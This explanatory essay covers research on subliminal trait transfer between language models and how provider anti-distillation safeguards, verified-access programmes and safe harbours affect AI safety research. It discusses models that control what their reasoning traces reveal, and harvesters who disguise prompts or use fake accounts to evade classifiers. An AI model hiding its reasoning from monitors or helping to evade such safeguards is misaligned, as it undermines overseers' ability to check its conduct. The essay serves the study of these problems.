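Much safety research resembles the experiment in case (d). Researchers train one model on another's outputs to learn what the first passes on. They often fine-tune a model on bad data to make it go wrong, so they can study how that happens. They also build tools for looking inside models, send thousands of test prompts, and ask to read reasoning traces. Providers restrict activities similar to each of these, and one line of experiments that began in 2025 involves most of them.

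### Passing on a love of cats

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues, who repeated and extended the work, describe the procedure.

The experimenters give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, which removes any mention of cats, and keep 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tune a student model on those lists, without the instructions about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. Sometimes it names cats.

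Although a love of cats is harmless, the experiment matters to developers who train on another model's answers, because they usually filter those answers first and assume the filter removes whatever they don't want the student to learn. The experiment is also relevant to the providers' case against harvesting. Anthropic argues that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. Experiments of this kind could help show how much of a teacher model's caution carries over to its students.

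Researchers don't fully agree on how the trait passes from teacher to student. One proposal is that some tokens are entangled, so that anything that makes "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Other researchers traced the signal to places in the lists where the teacher and the student would predict different tokens. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect disappeared.

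Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but fragile. They trained most of their students with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

B and A are two thin matrices, α scales the change, and the rank r limits how complicated the change can be. Transfer was usually strongest at an intermediate rank that varied by animal. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, the rank Cloud and colleagues had used for open models. The preference for eagles needed rank 64, and the preference for dolphins never transferred. The student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

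The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues changed the name to Claude and the maker to Anthropic in both training and testing, the best result for wolves rose to 75.8%. They also switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the addition was on only at the word "Qwen", and very little remained when it was on everywhere else.

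This makes accidental transfer between models look less alarming than it did in 2025. But Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't give details of how that service trains a model, so Nief and colleagues worked on open models. The two sets of results are consistent if the service uses something like LoRA. Otherwise the explanation is at best incomplete, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which method the service uses.

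### Repeating the experiment on a commercial assistant

If a university group ran a similar experiment with Claude as the teacher, it would have to send more than 10,000 nearly identical requests from one account to collect the numbers. That traffic would fit two of Anthropic's three hallmarks of a distillation attack, concentrated volume and repetitive prompts. It wouldn't fit the third, content that is valuable for training, since lists of arbitrary numbers presumably have very little training value. A person reviewing the account would quickly notice this, but a detector that measures only how unusual the traffic is would miss it.

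Training the student on those lists requires Anthropic's permission. An exact replication, in which the teacher and the student start from the same model, also requires a provider that sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI does. The group's requests for help with the code might be flagged too, although a small LoRA run is very different from the projects that Anthropic means to restrict.

Testing takes by far the most requests. Nief and colleagues' main comparison of prompts for wolves combined three training prompts, three test prompts and eight ranks. At 5,000 answers for each combination, and with the six datasets they normally used, that comes to

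3 × 3 × 8 × 5,000 × 6 = 2,160,000 answers

for one animal. Anthropic attributed 400,000 exchanges to Xiaomi. Nief and colleagues ran their students themselves, so no provider saw the traffic, but on a commercial fine-tuning service every one of those answers would pass through the provider's systems.

Claude's watermark could interfere too, because it affects which digits Claude picks when several would do equally well. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer depends on how the teacher picks its digits. The cat trait transferred best when the teacher always took its most likely token, and the eagle trait transferred better when it chose more randomly. A group using Claude's numbers might therefore measure a mixture of the trait and the watermark. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the effect may be negligible.

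A natural next step for a safety researcher would be to test whether traits also pass through reasoning traces, since many developers now train on them. That experiment would be even harder to run, because with Claude it would require the raw reasoning that Anthropic hides to prevent harvesting.

Researchers also want the traces because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few practical ways to catch it planning something its users wouldn't want. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Outsiders can't check that properly from summaries written by the provider. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with closer access, examined how well people could monitor the reasoning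 of the earlier Mythos 5, and Anthropic published the institute's results.

### Reports of harm, and one test

The day after Fable 5 came out with a hidden safeguard on frontier model development, one safety researcher described asking many friends in the field whether their work would trigger it. Almost none could tell, and they were extremely hesitant to use the model. The researcher was most concerned about safety work on pretraining, post-training and interpretability, which uses much of the same code as capability work. Understanding AI reported that critics also feared the restrictions would keep academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

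These reports of worry come from one circle of friends and a burst of online criticism, and they don't establish how many projects anyone delayed or dropped. Since Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days, the hidden version can't have spoiled much work. The visible version is easier to deal with because a researcher can try a request and see what happens. It still makes planning awkward, since a group applying for a year's funding has to guess whether a classifier will start flagging its code partway through.

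The closest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's own test, reported in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic sent the models single requests for help with code that had a clear AI safety purpose, and counted refusals. Mythos 5 refused least often. Fable 5 refused slightly more often, but still less than every earlier Claude model tested.

That result is encouraging about the model, which might otherwise refuse a request to build a deceptive model for study. It is much weaker evidence about the safeguards, because real projects run over hundreds of requests, most of which don't mention what the code is for. A count of refusals would also have missed the answers that the hidden safeguard weakened. Anthropic revised the system card when it made the safeguard visible, but the list of changes doesn't mention repeating this test, so the result probably doesn't cover the version that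 researchers now use.

Anthropic could easily run a better test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic could give both models the same twenty real safety projects, count how often Fable 5 hands work to a weaker model, and have experts compare the results without knowing which model produced them. Its staff already use Mythos 5 for similar projects, and the system card's examples include investigating a new steering direction and translating prompts for safety evaluations.

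### Safety methods that build better models

A provider could exempt safety research from restrictions that get in its way, but separating it from capability research is difficult because the two use many of the same methods and sometimes produce the same results. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop it to get models to do what people want, and it later made chatbots useful enough to sell.

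Research on subliminal learning is also dual-use, on a smaller scale. Someone who knows which settings pass a teacher model's quirks on to its student also knows how to distil a model without them. Data that makes a model misbehave for study could help someone who wants a model without safeguards. Researchers can use a set of hard test questions with a reliable grader to evaluate a model, and others can use the same set to train one.

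Exempting safety research by subject would also let in capability work, some of it from people acting in good faith. A large laboratory's alignment team may sincerely want to make its model more honest, but the same work may make the model a stronger competitor. Harvesters would quickly learn to mention alignment in their prompts, so a classifier that exempted those prompts would be useless. But if the classifier ignored the word, it would keep flagging safety researchers.

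Here too, the size of an experiment is more informative than its subject. Nief and colleagues mostly used a student with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 lists of numbers. Nobody could turn that into a rival to Claude, whatever their motives. Safety researchers often work at this scale because they want to isolate one effect cheaply. A few need something much larger, for instance to learn whether an effect grows with the model, and a provider has the best reason to ask questions about those projects. In either case, somebody has to tell the provider the student's size and purpose, and the provider needs some reason to believe them.

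### Verified access today

Providers already do this in cybersecurity, where the same skills serve defenders and attackers. By June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations and giving those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, while Anthropic was choosing partners for its Mythos models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total number of Mythos partners at about 200, with the new ones in 15 countries.

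The arrangements have since become more formal. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is open to approved customers on any paid plan, including individual plans, and since October it has offered three levels of access, up from one. Verification makes even more difference for biologists. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August but still described the model as not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. A Life Sciences Verification Program now gives vetted people and organisations access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards.

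Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access*, the sign-up page for organisations that want the less restricted model, lists only cybersecurity and life sciences research. A virologist can therefore apply for fuller access to study dangerous viruses, but there is no equivalent programme for alignment researchers who want to study Claude.

By May 2025, researchers working on safety and alignment could apply for free API credits through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, which did not include access to nonpublic or experimental models. OpenAI has a similar program, whose credits last a year and work only on its publicly available models. Participants remain bound by the usual policies.

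Credits pay for the 50,000 prompts in case (b), but an automated system can still close the account that sends them. One question OpenAI answers for applicants comes from a researcher who thinks the company banned their account because of their research, which suggests that this has happened more than once. The answer begins by repeating that safety researchers still have to follow the rules.

These schemes are also slow compared with how often providers replace their models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to deliver the credits, so a researcher who just misses a deadline could wait about four months. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days. At that pace, the model a researcher applied to study might no longer be current when the credits arrive. Researchers who change universities have to apply again.

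The deepest access goes to very few people. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the non-profit evaluator METR. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff have desks and hardware at the company and can use roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with that team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

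These evaluators can examine things that no API customer can see. But their role is to assess Anthropic's risks, and a graduate student with an idea about how traits spread between models is unlikely to get the same access.

### Safe harbours

Companies could also protect good-faith research without requiring researchers to join a programme first. In 2024 a group led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre proposed a legal and technical safe harbour for independent evaluation. Companies would promise neither to sue people who tested their models in good faith nor to suspend their accounts. To keep impostors out, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies decide whose accounts deserve protection.

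Davidson and colleagues propose a "Research Use" addendum that would come close to this. They argue that researchers shouldn't count on today's tolerance, because terms usually get stricter over time and social media companies have cut back researchers' access to their data. They also think independent testing matters more as organisations start to use AI in job interviews and police interviews.

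A safe harbour would most help people who test models, including the benchmark group in case (b) and anyone who looks for ways around an assistant's guardrails. It would help the safety group in case (d) only if it also covered training on outputs, which is a larger concession. A promise not to sue or ban researchers also wouldn't stop a classifier from blocking answers. For that, the provider would have to change the classifier's settings for particular accounts, so it would again need to know who is behind them.

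A safe harbour for good-faith research needn't weaken a provider's case against harvesting campaigns, because a harvester with an invented identity couldn't honestly claim good faith. It is harder to settle who decides whether the research was genuine when that is disputed.

### Impostors

The most practical objection to verified access is that harvesters would target it. They have already exploited educational, security-research and start-up accounts, and a programme that relaxed the safeguards on AI research would attract them more than any of these, because its users would be allowed to do what harvesters want.

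Limits on volume would remove much of the attraction. If each verified group could collect 50,000 answers for training, a laboratory that wanted the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would need

151,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 3,020

approved groups. Alibaba had a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, so the number alone wouldn't deter it. But inventing 3,000 research groups, each with a named leader, an institution that answers the phone and a plausible project, is far more work than opening 3,000 accounts with stolen cards. The limit would be too low for some honest projects, and the provider could consider those individually.

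It would be less effective for hidden reasoning, because even a small amount may be very useful to a rival. A provider could let researchers run their analysis on its own computers and take away only the results. That would work well for measuring how often a model's reasoning mentions its grader, but it would be cumbersome for training a student model on the traces.

A genuine university researcher can still pass data on to a company, and no identity check will reveal that in advance. Universities that license sensitive datasets already deal with this problem by making one person responsible and no longer dealing with people who break the agreement.

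### People without an institution

Verification works best for people who already hold a position at a recognised institution. Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists requires a principal investigator, or someone equivalent, at an academic or non-profit institution. An AI safety programme that copied this rule would exclude independent researchers and people between jobs, who do some of the field's work. The rule can be less strict, as in Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which offers up to $50,000 in credits per project and lets any researcher apply.

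Access also tends to go to people with connections. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its Mythos Preview model. A three-person safety group can't spend two months lobbying the way a large security company can.

Some foreign researchers can't get verified at all. Anthropic won't sell its service to a safety researcher in Shanghai, for example, because of a national security policy that a research programme couldn't easily override. As a result, the people best placed to study how Chinese models inherit traits from American ones can't lawfully use the American ones.

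### A competitor as gatekeeper

Even a generous programme lets a company decide who may study its product. A provider could turn down a group because its last paper was embarrassing, and blame a lack of capacity. It could also favour projects likely to improve its own models. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done either, but outsiders would struggle to find out, since a rejected proposal leaves no published result.

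This conflict of interest is greater in AI research than in biology. Anthropic has little commercial reason to hinder a virologist, but an AI researcher may be working on an open model that competes with Claude or testing a claim that matters to Anthropic's investors.

Anthropic's agreement with METR deals with some of this. IT之家 reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest, citing the auditing industry's troubles, and want stronger government oversight.

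Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic invited METR, and METR's staff depend on Anthropic for their desks, computers and passwords.

A closer model for ordinary researchers may be the law on social media. Davidson and colleagues point out that EU and British legislation provides for access to platforms' data, but that it is unclear whether these laws cover language models. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator, not the platform, decides which researchers qualify. Regulators can be slow, and one overseeing language models would need staff who could tell a safety experiment from a distillation pipeline. Until such a scheme exists,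 the safety group in case (d) has to write to Anthropic for permission to train its small model.
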